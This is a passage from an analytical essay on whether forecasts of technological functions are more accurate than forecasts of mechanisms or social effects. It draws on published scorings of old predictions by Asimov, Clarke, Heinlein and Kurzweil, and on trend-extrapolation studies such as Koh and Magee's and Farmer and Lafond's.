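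This difference in rules affects function and mechanism claims differently. If a claim succeeds whenever the thing exists by some date, adding a mechanism can never make the claim more probable. Under the 30 percent rule, it can. Suppose one person predicts a function in 20 years, and another predicts the same function in 20 years by a particular mechanism. The function arrives after 10 years by some other route, and the predicted mechanism arrives after 20. The rule accepts anything from year 14 to year 26, so the mechanism claim succeeds and the function claim fails because the function arrived too early. A researcher using this rule could therefore find no advantage for function claims even if functions were easier to foresee.

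The rule doesn't explain everything. Mullins applied it to 260 forecasts of more than 20 years, and 36 percent of them succeeded, so the choice of documents must also matter a good deal. Fye and colleagues discarded forecasts with horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so their "long term" ends about where Kott and Perconti's begins. Kott and Perconti required only that someone in a technologically developed country had a working version of the technology, which is an easier test to meet than wide use.

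### What the judges added

Old forecasts are often too vague to score as written, so scorers have to decide what they mean. Mullins's analysts used fixed definitions: "a few" years meant three, "soon" meant one to five years, "significant" growth meant more than 15 percent, and "substantial" growth meant more than 30 percent. They treated "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" alike, as predictions that the event would happen, and excluded forecasts that used "may" or "perhaps". These rules make the scoring consistent and repeatable, but the scores apply to the analysts' interpretations of the forecasts. The analysts rated four in ten of the verified forecasts as needing at least moderate interpretation.

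A forecast that names no mechanism can still be hard to judge, because its wording can describe more than one function. Gordon and Helmer's panel, for example, expected that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. Open Philanthropy points out that this could mean a universal vaccine, a single vaccine against several diseases, or wide delivery of vaccines against the important ones. Vaccines against individual diseases had been around since the early 1900s, so on the loosest reading the forecast had come true long before the panel made it. If the panel meant a universal vaccine, the forecast was wrong, because nobody had one in 2000.

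With a mechanism claim, the judge often has to decide whether the forecaster meant the device literally. Suppose a forecast says that satellites will bring telephone calls to remote farms, and the calls come by radio mast. One judge will mark the forecast wrong because it named satellites, while another will mark it right because the farms got telephone calls and satellites were only an example. Kott and Perconti's partial credit lets a judge choose a score in between. That is fair to the forecaster, but it makes functions and mechanisms harder to compare, because a mechanism claim can then earn half a mark for getting only the function right.

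These studies didn't score every forecast they collected. Kott and Perconti excluded statements too vague to assess, such as the "growing role of information". Mullins left 325 assessable forecasts unverified, for lack of time or of good enough information about what had happened. Vagueness is probably more common among function claims, so the function claims left in these studies are probably more precise than usual. It's hard to say how this affects the results, because precise claims are easier to get wrong, but the people who make them may also be better forecasters.

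### Information and hardware

The most consistent finding is that forecasts about information technology are more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Kott and Perconti's 38 statements about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control scored 0.87 on average, while the other 43, about weapons, protection and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Scores for individual categories ranged from 0.95 for sensing to 0.50 for weapons aimed at targets in direct view. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 if half-right forecasts count as wrong).

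Albright had found the same pattern for 1967 forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic technologies did better than the rest, though they couldn't explain why from their data. The three studies grouped technologies differently. Fye and colleagues' more successful group includes robots, while Kott and Perconti classed unmanned tanks and robotic scout vehicles as hardware and split the drones between their two groups.

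Function and mechanism claims are hard to compare in these forecasts because subject and wording tend to go together. Many of the military forecasts about information describe what somebody will be able to see or know, such as "Cameras will be able to see in bad weather, day or night". Forecasts about vehicles more often describe what will be inside them, such as "A vehicle will be powered by hydrogen-fuel cell". The gap between 0.87 and 0.65 could therefore mean that electronics was improving faster and more steadily than engines and armour, as Albright's explanation suggests. It could also mean that function claims do better than mechanism claims, and that forecasters happened to write more function claims about electronics, or both explanations could be true. Kott and Perconti say that the reasons are "far from obvious".

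You would need enough function claims about vehicles and enough mechanism claims about computers to tell these explanations apart. The published averages don't separate them.

Pooling several forecasters also affected the scores, because some of them contradicted each other. One of Kott and Perconti's sources predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, and another predicted that no ground or air platform would have one, so at least one of them had to be wrong. The sources disagreed over laser weapons in the same way. Both disagreements are among the nine statements in the lowest-scoring category, and the information group contains another, about whether battlefield networks could carry pictures. The effect is too small to account for the whole gap, but part of that 0.50 comes from experts disagreeing with each other.

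### Technologies that nobody predicted

All five studies evaluate only the forecasts that were written down, so they can't show how much the forecasters missed. Suppose 50 important military technologies appeared between 1995 and 2020, and a cautious forecaster predicted ten of them and nothing else. The hit rate would be 100 percent, but an army that relied on the forecaster would have been unprepared for the other 40. Kott and Perconti consider a missed technology just as serious as a false alarm, because an enemy may have invested in it, and they propose measuring such misses in future work.

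Measuring how many new technologies forecasters missed would be difficult, because someone would have to list everything that appeared, and the result would depend on whether the list contained functions or mechanisms. A list of new functions might be fairly short, but a list of new mechanisms could include every battery chemistry and chip layout, so even good forecasters who predicted mechanisms would appear to have missed nearly everything. A broad forecast about functions, by contrast, gets credit for inventions its author never imagined. For example, a forecast that commanders will be able to see the whole battlefield would count as having foreseen satellites, drones, balloons and soldiers with telephones, though it might not help an army decide what to buy.

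So the hit rates above probably overstate how well all forecasters did, and we can't tell whether they do so more for claims about functions. A forecaster who thinks in terms of functions might miss fewer surprises, because a new route to an expected function is only partly a surprise, but none of these studies measured that.

### From function to impact

Wise's result about effects is the clearest evidence on whether to forecast mechanisms, functions or effects. In his study, predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of technological change. This suggests that leaving out the mechanism isn't all that matters, because claims about effects pass the substitution test as easily as claims about functions do. Forecasting what a technology will do, rather than how, removes some conditions from a forecast, but forecasting its effects adds others,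 such as what people can afford, what they want and what else changes in the meantime.

In a small example from Mullins, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because somebody had developed one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. In the same study, only 18 percent of forecasts about the economy succeeded, compared with 37 percent of those about technology. That is only weak support for Wise, since most economic forecasts aren't about the effects of a particular invention, and more than half of those in the study came from scenarios, one of the less successful methods. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on reading a great many old predictions, also suggests that futurists are far better at judging what will be feasible than how it will affect society. It adds that they tend to be too optimistic about dates, but Fye and colleagues and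 Mullins both found errors about equally in each direction.

Some results point the other way. Kott and Perconti describe a study of 18 developments in mental health care, a field shaped by institutions and habits. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not, and they were right about 13, or 72 percent. Kott and Perconti also cite TechCast, a long-running project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries. At a ten-year horizon, its average error ranged from three years in one direction to one year in the other. Adoption may be easier to predict than deeper social consequences because you can count it and it often follows a curve.

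None of this settles whether functions are easier to predict than mechanisms. Wise's "technological changes" include both, so his result is equally consistent with two patterns. Functions could be the easiest to predict, with mechanisms and effects both harder, as someone who favours function claims would hope, or mechanisms could be the easiest, with functions harder and effects hardest.

The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for computing, has published scorecards of its own predictions since 2018. Its scorecard for 2024 rates technical success, impact on humanity and market adoption separately, so poor sales need not count against a forecast of function. However, the Society graded its own predictions over a horizon of about a year, and the three scores don't separate what a technology does from how it does it. Open Philanthropy notes that Tetlock and colleagues published further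 results from his long-range forecasts in 2023, but those forecasts covered topics such as elections, economic growth and defence spending, so they provide little evidence about forecasts of technology.

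## What happens when old forecasts are split into function and mechanism?

The averages in the large studies combine function claims with mechanism claims, so separating the two requires looking at individual predictions. Several people have published old predictions with a verdict on each. They weren't trying to compare functions with mechanisms, but a reader can sort the predictions into the two kinds and see how each did.

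### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. People kept replying that nobody can predict so far ahead, so he asked the research firm Arb to check how accurate some earlier forecasts had been. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they thought a lot about technology but were famous for entertaining fiction rather than for accurate predictions.

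Arb excluded the three men's fiction. It collected 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and searched them by eye and with software for predictions. Scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and counted near misses as ambiguous. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for a prediction with no trend behind it. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky kept only predictions with horizons of 30 years or more.

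Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. If those cases count as misses, the figures drop to 35, 40 and 28 percent. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, while Heinlein got 1 of 17. He argues that if today's AI forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, that is reason enough to take them seriously. This seems fair as a reply to people who think long-range prediction is hopeless. But he admits that he has no benchmark for a good score and had to judge by how hard the predictions looked.

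Arb also sorted the predictions by subject. One group is about what technology could do, and the other two are about how technology would interact with the economy or with culture. Karnofsky gives figures for the first group and for all the predictions together, so the figures for the other two combined follow by subtraction:

| Writer | What technology could do | Technology with the economy or culture |
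|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |

All three writers did better on the technology than on its effects, as Wise found for American predictions made before 1940. However, the first column includes mechanisms as well as functions. Karnofsky complains that many of Clarke's predictions were "deep in the weeds of how rocketry might work". Clarke scored lower than Asimov, but Asimov's 73 percent comes from only 15 predictions and the two men differed in plenty of other ways, so the gap doesn't show that Clarke scored lower because he wrote about mechanisms.

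### Kurzweil's 86 percent and 7 percent

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he assessed his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of 147 as correct, or 86 percent. Admirers often repeat this figure, including Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. In 2022 a former Google engineer graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 percent.

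Ratings from volunteers with no stake in the answer fell in between. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers each rated as many as they chose from 1 (true) to 5 (false). They rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group, from a website where volunteers earn points, was harsher, rating 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false.

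Armstrong recruited 34 people to rate 105 statements from Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, and to go by intuition if the wording was ambiguous. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 24 percent of the ratings were true or weakly true, and 52 percent were flatly false.

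Part of the gap between 86 and 7 percent arises because the two figures score different predictions. Kurzweil's 86 percent covers predictions made about ten years ahead, while the Wikipedia list draws on several books and includes many predictions about 2019. Armstrong's volunteers found that Kurzweil's predictions were much less accurate at 20 years than at ten.

The graders also had different standards for a correct prediction. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. The engineer marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. A more lenient grader might have called it partly true, and someone who split it into four predictions would have counted one success and three failures.

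Splitting a forecast can also raise the forecaster's score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, though most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's volunteers scored this as two statements. The first is false and the second is true, so Kurzweil gets half marks even though the technology didn't arrive.

People scoring the same predictions disagreed. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong drew ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 at random and judged five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one unclassifiable. A reader who scored the same ten put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20 percent, mainly because he wanted every part of a prediction to be right. The reader added that Kurzweil would have done better if scored sentence by sentence.

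The hit rate also depends on how the ratings are counted. For 2019, volunteers gave the top mark, "true", in 12 percent of their ratings, but that is a share of ratings, not of predictions. The engineer pointed out that if you first average the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 predictions round to "true". But 3 percent isn't a fair hit rate either, because any disagreement among the volunteers pulls the average towards the middle. For the same reason, averaging reduces the share that are plainly false, from about half to 32 of the 105.

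Leniency about dates raises Kurzweil's score only modestly. According to Diamandis, 12 of his 127 successes were only "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without them his score falls from 86 to 78 percent. It seems reasonable to hold him to his dates, since IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports him as saying that he began studying technological change because so many technology businesses fail through bad timing.

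The engineer gave credit for predictions that came true by a different route from the one the forecaster had described, and said that a stricter reading would have lowered many of the scores. So even when judged by function, Kurzweil scored far below 86 percent.

Some signs suggest that Kurzweil was better at predicting functions than mechanisms. A reader of Armstrong's results commented in 2020 that Kurzweil's software predictions had held up better than his hardware ones. Silicon still dominated, and there was no sign of the carbon-nanotube chips he had expected by 2019. But translation apps that work in ordinary conversation and glasses with live captions had arrived in the previous few years.

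But some of his worst failures were predictions about functions. Armstrong's volunteers unanimously rated five of the 2019 predictions false, and all five were about virtual reality or something close to it. One was that electronic communication could fool you about whether another person was physically in the room, and another was that simulated touch would be fully convincing.

### Sorting two published lists

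To go beyond impressions, you need a rule for sorting the predictions, and you need to write it down before you start, because it's easy to bend it once you know which predictions came true. The rule used here has two steps:

1. A claim about how widely people will use something, or what will follow from it, is an impact claim.
2. The remaining claims get the substitution test, from the point of view of the person who wants the result, such as a traveller or a scientist. Claims that would be false if someone achieved the result by another method are mechanism claims, and the rest are function claims. A method introduced by "perhaps" doesn't count.

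The first list comes from Muehlhauser, who prints the four best-rated and the four worst-rated of the 100 forecasts in *The Year 2000*, as judged by Albright's panel. The second is Karnofsky's eight examples of predictions by Asimov and Clarke, with two hits and two misses for each writer. He gives no matching set for Heinlein. Nobody chose these predictions with functions and mechanisms in mind, but they aren't random samples, and half of each list is successful by design. The counts below therefore can't be used to estimate a hit rate, but they can be used to check whether function claims are more common among the successes. One reader sorted the 16 predictions, and the result is only an illustration.

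| Kind of claim | *The Year 2000*: best-rated / worst-rated | Asimov and Clarke: right / wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 1 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Mechanism | 2 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 6 |
| Impact | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

Two of the four function claims succeeded, and the mechanism claims split almost evenly between success and failure, so there's no sign that either kind does better. The successful function claims are *The Year 2000*'s prediction of cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", and Asimov's 1964 prediction that people would use telephone screens to read documents and passages from books. Both failed function claims are about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years, so they are hardly independent.

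The successful mechanism claims include direct satellite broadcasts to homes and a long list of uses for lasers. The failures include Clarke's fusion-powered factories for extracting metals from the sea and Asimov's vehicles that would travel a foot or two off the ground. The only impact claim is "Pervasive business use of computers."

You could reasonably count four of the mechanism claims as function claims. Clarke said in 1964 that communications satellites would let us contact friends anywhere on Earth, and you could treat the satellites as incidental. *The Year 2000* forecast inexpensive and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence, which is a function claim except for the word "ground-based". The other two are about unmanned craft on Mars. Whether the craft are unmanned is incidental to a scientist who wants to know what Mars is like, but essential to somebody who wants to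 know whether people will get there. If you move all four, the function claims are four right and four wrong and the mechanism claims three right and four wrong, which doesn't show an advantage either.

A better way to see how much the mechanisms made the forecasts less accurate is to remove them from the six failed mechanism claims and check whether what remains came true. *The Year 2000* predicted that people would use nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and generating power. People do mine, excavate and generate power, but they already did in 1967, so without the mechanism the claim is true but no longer predicts anything. The same is true of Asimov's hovering vehicles, since all that remains is that people travel overland. It is partly true of Clarke's sea factories, because companies were already extracting magnesium and bromine from seawater when he wrote.

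The missile defence forecast still fails without its mechanism, because nobody had a cheap and effective system of any kind by 2000. Clarke's prediction of explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983 also still fails. The last of the six is Asimov's three-dimensional television, a transparent cube that would show life-size ballet at a World's Fair in 2014. You could argue that virtual-reality headsets provided the function, so this is the only case where deleting the mechanism might turn a failure into an interesting success.

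### Fast ships and microfilm

Deleting the mechanism can leave a very good forecast. In December 1900, John Elfreth Watkins Jr. predicted in the *Ladies' Home Journal* that within a hundred years, fast electric ships, supported above the waves on runners, would go from New York to Liverpool in two days. The ocean liner record for crossing the Atlantic, set by the *United States* in 1952, is about three and a half days, but by 1960 an airliner could fly from New York to London in about seven hours.

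Watkins considered aircraft and concluded that they wouldn't be able to compete with ships for passengers or freight. He correctly predicted fast Atlantic crossings but rejected the one mechanism that made them possible. His forecast would have been useful to a traveller planning for the later 20th century, but a shipbuilder who relied on it might have gone bankrupt. It wouldn't have helped a grain merchant much either, because wheat still crosses the Atlantic by sea and takes more than a week.

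The other famous case is the memex, which Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, described in *The Atlantic* in July 1945. It was a desk in which you would keep all your books, records and letters on microfilm and call them up on screens using a keyboard and levers. You could also link any two items and build long trails of links through your library. People now do all this using computers instead of microfilm.

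The memex was a private library, so the many people who say that Bush foresaw the World Wide Web give him too much credit. To share a trail with a friend, you would photograph it and hand over the film for the friend to insert in another memex. Users couldn't read a stranger's pages from the other side of the world, which is most of what people use the web for. Bush also gave no date, so his forecast could never have counted as a failure. Douglas Engelbart and Ted Nelson, who both worked on early systems of linked text, credited his essay as an influence, so he helped to bring about what he described.

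Forecasters have also been right about mechanisms, and people tell these two stories because the contrast between function and mechanism is so striking. Bush expected future advanced calculating machines to be electrical and at least a hundred times faster than those of 1945. Watkins predicted wireless telephones that would span the world. In 1950 Clarke said that the first surveys of the planets would probably use unmanned rockets that carried television equipment and didn't try to land. Karnofsky doesn't think this was especially bold, but an engineer could have used it to decide what to build, unlike a forecast that "we will find out what Mars looks like."

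And some function claims fail however you interpret them. Heinlein predicted that "cancer, the common cold, and tooth decay will all be conquered". He specified no drug or treatment, so any cure at all would have made him right. (Elsewhere he predicted that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, which turned out to be one of his better forecasts.)

### How hindsight helps function claims

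Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias can also lead them to interpret the wording of old forecasts in light of what happened. Function claims are especially vulnerable because they are so unspecific. If a forecast says that people will "communicate instantly", a judge can match it to any communication device invented since.

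Arb's scoring shows how this happens even when the forecast names a mechanism. Heinlein had predicted that a giant radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft across a continent. The scorer marked this as right, apparently because of autopilots and an American airborne command post. A reader objected that no central computer flies the planes, and Arb changed the verdict to ambiguous, though the reader still considered the forecast a complete miss. The scorer had probably noticed that flying had become much more automated and counted that as the system Heinlein described. Arb at least made such errors easy to find by publishing its data and offering $5 for every cell it had to correct.

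Other readers wanted Arb to be more generous. One pointed out that in 2014 a headset could show you a life-size, three-dimensional ballerina, which did the job of Asimov's cube better. Another wanted partial credit for Asimov's prediction that laser beams would replace radio waves and electric currents in communication, because optical fibres now carry so much of our data. An Arb researcher thought, from the context, that Asimov meant beams sent through open space, an idea that excited people at the time. Both readers have a point if you judge by function, but they seem to have started with a modern device and worked backwards to a function that fit it, which Asimov's first readers couldn't do.

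It's also hard to judge afterwards how difficult a prediction was. Arb first rated Clarke's forecast about contacting friends anywhere on Earth as difficult, then lowered the rating to 3, meaning speculative but on trend. Karnofsky disagrees with the change. The people judging the difficulty had grown up with telephones that worked nearly everywhere, and had to guess how strange the idea seemed in 1964.

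Naming a mechanism often makes a forecast easier to judge. Muehlhauser notes that Albright's panel agreed strongly about direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, which either existed in 2000 or didn't. The panel agreed much less about "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which specifies no technique, so a generous judge could count almost any new exercise machine.

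Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* gives a rough idea of how much scores depend on the judge. Spicer had an OpenAI model find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already scored. Ten of the predictions it found matched Arb's, and seven of those ten received the same score. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's, so two independent judges might agree less often. An earlier model's count of the predictions in the same article varied from 6 to 17. With disagreement on this scale, a difference of a few percentage points between function claims and mechanism claims would mean very little.

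A reader of Armstrong's work suggested a way to measure how generous judges are. Some judges would see the original forecast, such as "technology X will be ubiquitous", and others would see its opposite, "technology X will not be ubiquitous". If 60 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second say that their version came true, the total is 115 percent, and the excess over 100 suggests that the judges are giving credit to whatever they read. Running the test separately on function claims and mechanism claims would show whether judges are more generous to function claims in hindsight, and roughly how much to lower those claims' scores to correct for it.

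## Can a performance trend be extended without knowing what drives it?

A numerical forecast leaves less room for generous judging. If somebody predicts that a kilogram of battery will store 300 watt-hours by 2020, nobody has to decide afterwards what "pervasive" or "instantly" meant. This is one attraction of forecasting from graphs, which is also the method that focuses most on function. The forecaster picks a measure of what users get, plots the best value anyone had achieved by each date, using any mechanism, and extends the line.

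### One line across many machines

The American physicist Robert Ayres championed a version of this method in the 1960s, using envelope curves. A single technology often improves along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as engineers run out of ways to make it better. MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* describes plotting the S-curves of successive technologies that provide the same benefit, drawing a larger curve that just touches each of them, and extending the larger curve. This assumes that another technology will take over when today's levels off, but you don't have to say which one.

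The justification for extending a trend without knowing what drives it is mostly that trends tend to continue. In *Turning Point*, Ayres (2006) cites his old defence of envelope curves when he gives the strongest argument for continued economic growth, which is that the future is more likely to continue past trends than to break with them. But the paper is about the possible end of exponential growth, so he evidently didn't think past trends were guaranteed to continue.

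Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, choose what to plot more systematically. They classify technologies by what they do (such as store, transport or transform) and what they do it to (matter, energy or information). A battery stores energy, and a telephone cable transports information. Koh and Magee measure each function with a "functional performance metric", which usually divides something people want by something they have to give up to get it, as in watt-hours per kilogram.

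From 1884 to 2005, the energy that the best battery could store per kilogram grew by 2.8 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. The trend held even as the leading battery changed from lead-acid to lithium-polymer. Calculations per second grew much faster, by 36.8 percent a year from 1890 to 2004, doubling roughly every two years. Of the 14 metrics that Koh and Magee studied in this paper and an earlier one on information technology, only engine power per dollar showed clear signs of levelling off. They suggest that requirements for fuel economy, quieter running and cleaner exhaust had added to the cost. If so, engines were still improving in ways that the metric didn't measure.

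Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, thinks this continuity helps explain why Gordon Moore's forecast did so well. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling about every year. Magee argues that Moore was unknowingly extending a trend in calculating power that was already about 50 years old.

The usual alternative explanation for Moore's law is that the forecast fulfilled itself, because chip companies planned around it. Magee replies that more than 40 long-run trends have been exponential, at rates from about 1 to 45 percent a year, and that nobody had predicted the others. He adds that an S-curve fitted to Moore's original data would have put the ceiling below 10,000 components per chip, while chips had about a billion by 2008. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases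 in the standard ways of estimating S-curves and notes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels.

However, these functional trends depend on mechanisms more than they appear to. Before electricity, factories transmitted power with ropes, belts and shafts. Koh and Magee measure power transmission as power times distance, and on that measure mechanical transmission has improved by 0.7 percent a year and electrical transmission by 13.2 percent. They acknowledge that the slope for the whole function changed significantly when electricity was introduced. Just before then, a forecaster would have done better to learn about dynamos than to extend the existing trend, which would have predicted far too little progress.

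Energy storage will face a similar problem. In 2005 capacitors stored only about a hundredth as much energy per kilogram as the best batteries, but they were improving by 14.8 percent a year. If you extend both trends, capacitors overtake batteries in the 2040s, and from then on the best storage device improves by 14.8 percent a year. If you instead extend the trend for the function of storing energy, whatever the device, improvement continues at 2.8 percent a year. To choose between these contradictory forecasts, you would have to ask how a capacitor stores charge and how much room engineers have left to improve it.

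### How fast the errors grow

Koh and Magee fitted their lines to data they already had, which doesn't show that anyone could have used the lines to predict. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this by hindcasting. They made forecasts using only the data available by some past date, then compared them with what happened. For most tests, they took six years of costs for a technology, calculated the average yearly change on a logarithmic scale, and extended it from the latest cost. The forecasts used no information about why the cost was changing.

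Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shocks. From this they derive how large the errors should be for a forecast *τ* years ahead based on the last *m* yearly changes. If you measure errors in units of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation, then

expected squared error = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

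The *τ* in the brackets accounts for the accumulation of shocks. The *τ*²/*m* accounts for error in the slope, which the forecaster has estimated from only *m* changes. Even a small mistake in the slope makes the forecast further off every year. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate the size of the fluctuations.

With five yearly changes in the data, taking the square root of the formula gives a typical error of about 1.5 yearly fluctuations after one year, 8 after ten and 14 after twenty. For a technology whose cost usually fluctuates by 10 percent a year, the forecast would typically be off by a factor of about two at ten years and four at twenty. With 16 yearly changes, the typical error at twenty years is about half as large.

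Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. They could account for this by assuming that good years tend to follow good years, but they chose the strength of that tendency to match the errors after seeing them. There was also some evidence that, beyond 11 years, progress was slower than the trend had suggested.

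If you know how large the errors in a trend forecast usually are, you can attach probabilities to its predictions. Farmer and Lafond expected the price of solar panels to keep falling by about 10 percent a year after 2013, but they also gave a roughly 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Most of the forecasts in the earlier sections did not include a margin of error like this.

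Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't improved by a statistically significant amount. They judged improvement from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have seen. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They report that their main results aren't sensitive to which data they include, but a planner in the 1960s would still have needed to know whether nuclear power would improve.

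Their test is good evidence that you can forecast a cost without knowing its causes, but it doesn't compare functions with mechanisms, so it doesn't show that trends in functions are steadier. Many of the 53 lines are for particular products, such as polystyrene, transistors and solar panels. To a household that wants cheap electricity, a solar panel is a mechanism, and cost trends differed greatly between mechanisms. Over about the same period, solar panels became over 2,000 times cheaper after inflation, while nuclear electricity generally became two or three times more expensive. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend.

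Adding a cause may not improve the forecast much. A follow-up by Lafond and others, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compares two rules. In one, costs fall by a steady percentage each year. In the other, Wright's law, they fall by a steady percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, as you would expect if manufacturers learn from experience. In the vast majority of cases, the two rules made errors of similar size in the same direction. But total production tends to rise with time, so the rules usually give nearly the same forecast. Their forecasts would differ if production suddenly boomed or stopped, which is when knowing the cause would be most useful.

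### What the chip engineers knew

Dan Luu, a former Google engineer who graded Kurzweil's predictions harshly, makes the best argument against extending a trend without knowing what drives it. He complains that Kurzweil looks at "the general shape of the curve and not the mechanism", and so missed the end of Dennard scaling, which chip engineers expected.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. If they halve its dimensions and voltage, four times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch about twice as fast. Each uses about a quarter of the power, because it runs on half the voltage and half the current. The new chip is therefore much faster but gives off about the same heat as before.

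Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and the leak gets much worse at low voltages, so by the mid-2000s engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further. They kept shrinking transistors, but they could no longer make them all switch faster without overheating the chip. Luu, who was following the industry's published roadmaps when Kurzweil was writing, says lecturers were already discussing this limit in undergraduate classes.

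Kurzweil answered this objection in 2005 with the envelope-curve argument. He accepted that any particular technology follows an S-curve, but argued that somebody would inevitably invent a new one to keep exponential growth going. Whether events proved him right depends on which programs a user runs. Chip makers responded to the heat problem by putting several processors on each chip. Programs that could divide up their work, such as those that train neural networks, went on getting much faster, while programs that have to do one step after another gained far less.

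Luu also accuses Kurzweil of "rounding up", a different fault from ignoring the mechanism. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. According to Luu, the true figures were about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the graph since 1950 was close to a straight line. Someone who knew nothing about medicine could have made a much better forecast by extending that line, so this failure is evidence against Kurzweil's figures rather than against extending trends. Knowing the cause would also have helped, because much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up, which can't continue indefinitely.

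### A line that stopped

The top speed at which people have travelled is a purely functional measure, and its trend ended abruptly. In *Future Shock* (1970), the futurist Alvin Toffler gave the record as 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit soon afterwards, and invited readers to imagine the rest. Luu thinks Toffler tended to pick trends that were about to stop. The crew of Apollo 10 reached almost 25,000 miles an hour in 1969, and nobody has gone much faster since. A straight line on a logarithmic scale from 1938 to Apollo 10, extended to 2026, gives a speed of about 50 million miles an hour, or 7 percent of the speed of light.

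People could have foreseen that the trend in speed might stall by asking what the extra speed was for. A spacecraft in low orbit starts to climb away from the Earth much above 18,000 miles an hour, so going faster doesn't help anyone reach another city. Airliners face a much lower limit, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and flying faster than sound burns a lot of fuel and makes a boom that people on the ground hate. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but airliners today fly no faster than the jets of the 1960s.

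The trend might have lasted longer with a different measure of the same function. In *Toward green mobility*, Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer also treat speed as something that successive transport technologies increase, and they project it 50 to 100 years ahead. But they focus on the average distance people travel in a day, which they expect to reach hundreds of kilometres. That average could keep rising long after top speed has stopped increasing, because more people take planes and fast trains.

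Even when a trend continues, it may be a poor guide to how people will use the technology. In 1998 the business writer Patrick Dixon correctly predicted that telephone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. As Luu points out, Dixon also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread even faster than they did, which should have made him question why homes would need so many lines.

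### Does it help to know the subject?

Luu tried to learn which forecasting methods work by grading futurists from a list on Wikipedia. All of them did badly, so Luu added some people who, from memory, seemed to have been accurate. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who in 2004 made nine predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu scored him at 4.5 out of 9, or 7 to 8 by a looser standard. Others were Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and their colleagues at Microsoft, who foresaw in internal memos from the 1990s that the web browser would become a more important software platform than Windows. Their dates were too vague to score, but Luu found the memos more impressive than Yegge's list because their predictions were much more ambitious.

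Luu attributes these successes to deep knowledge of the subject and to the huge amount of information that flows through companies like Amazon and Microsoft. But Luu admits that choosing people from memory could bias the result, because it's easy to remember the experts who were right and forget equally knowledgeable ones who were wrong. Luu mentions Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates and had information just as good, but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get a significant share of the market.

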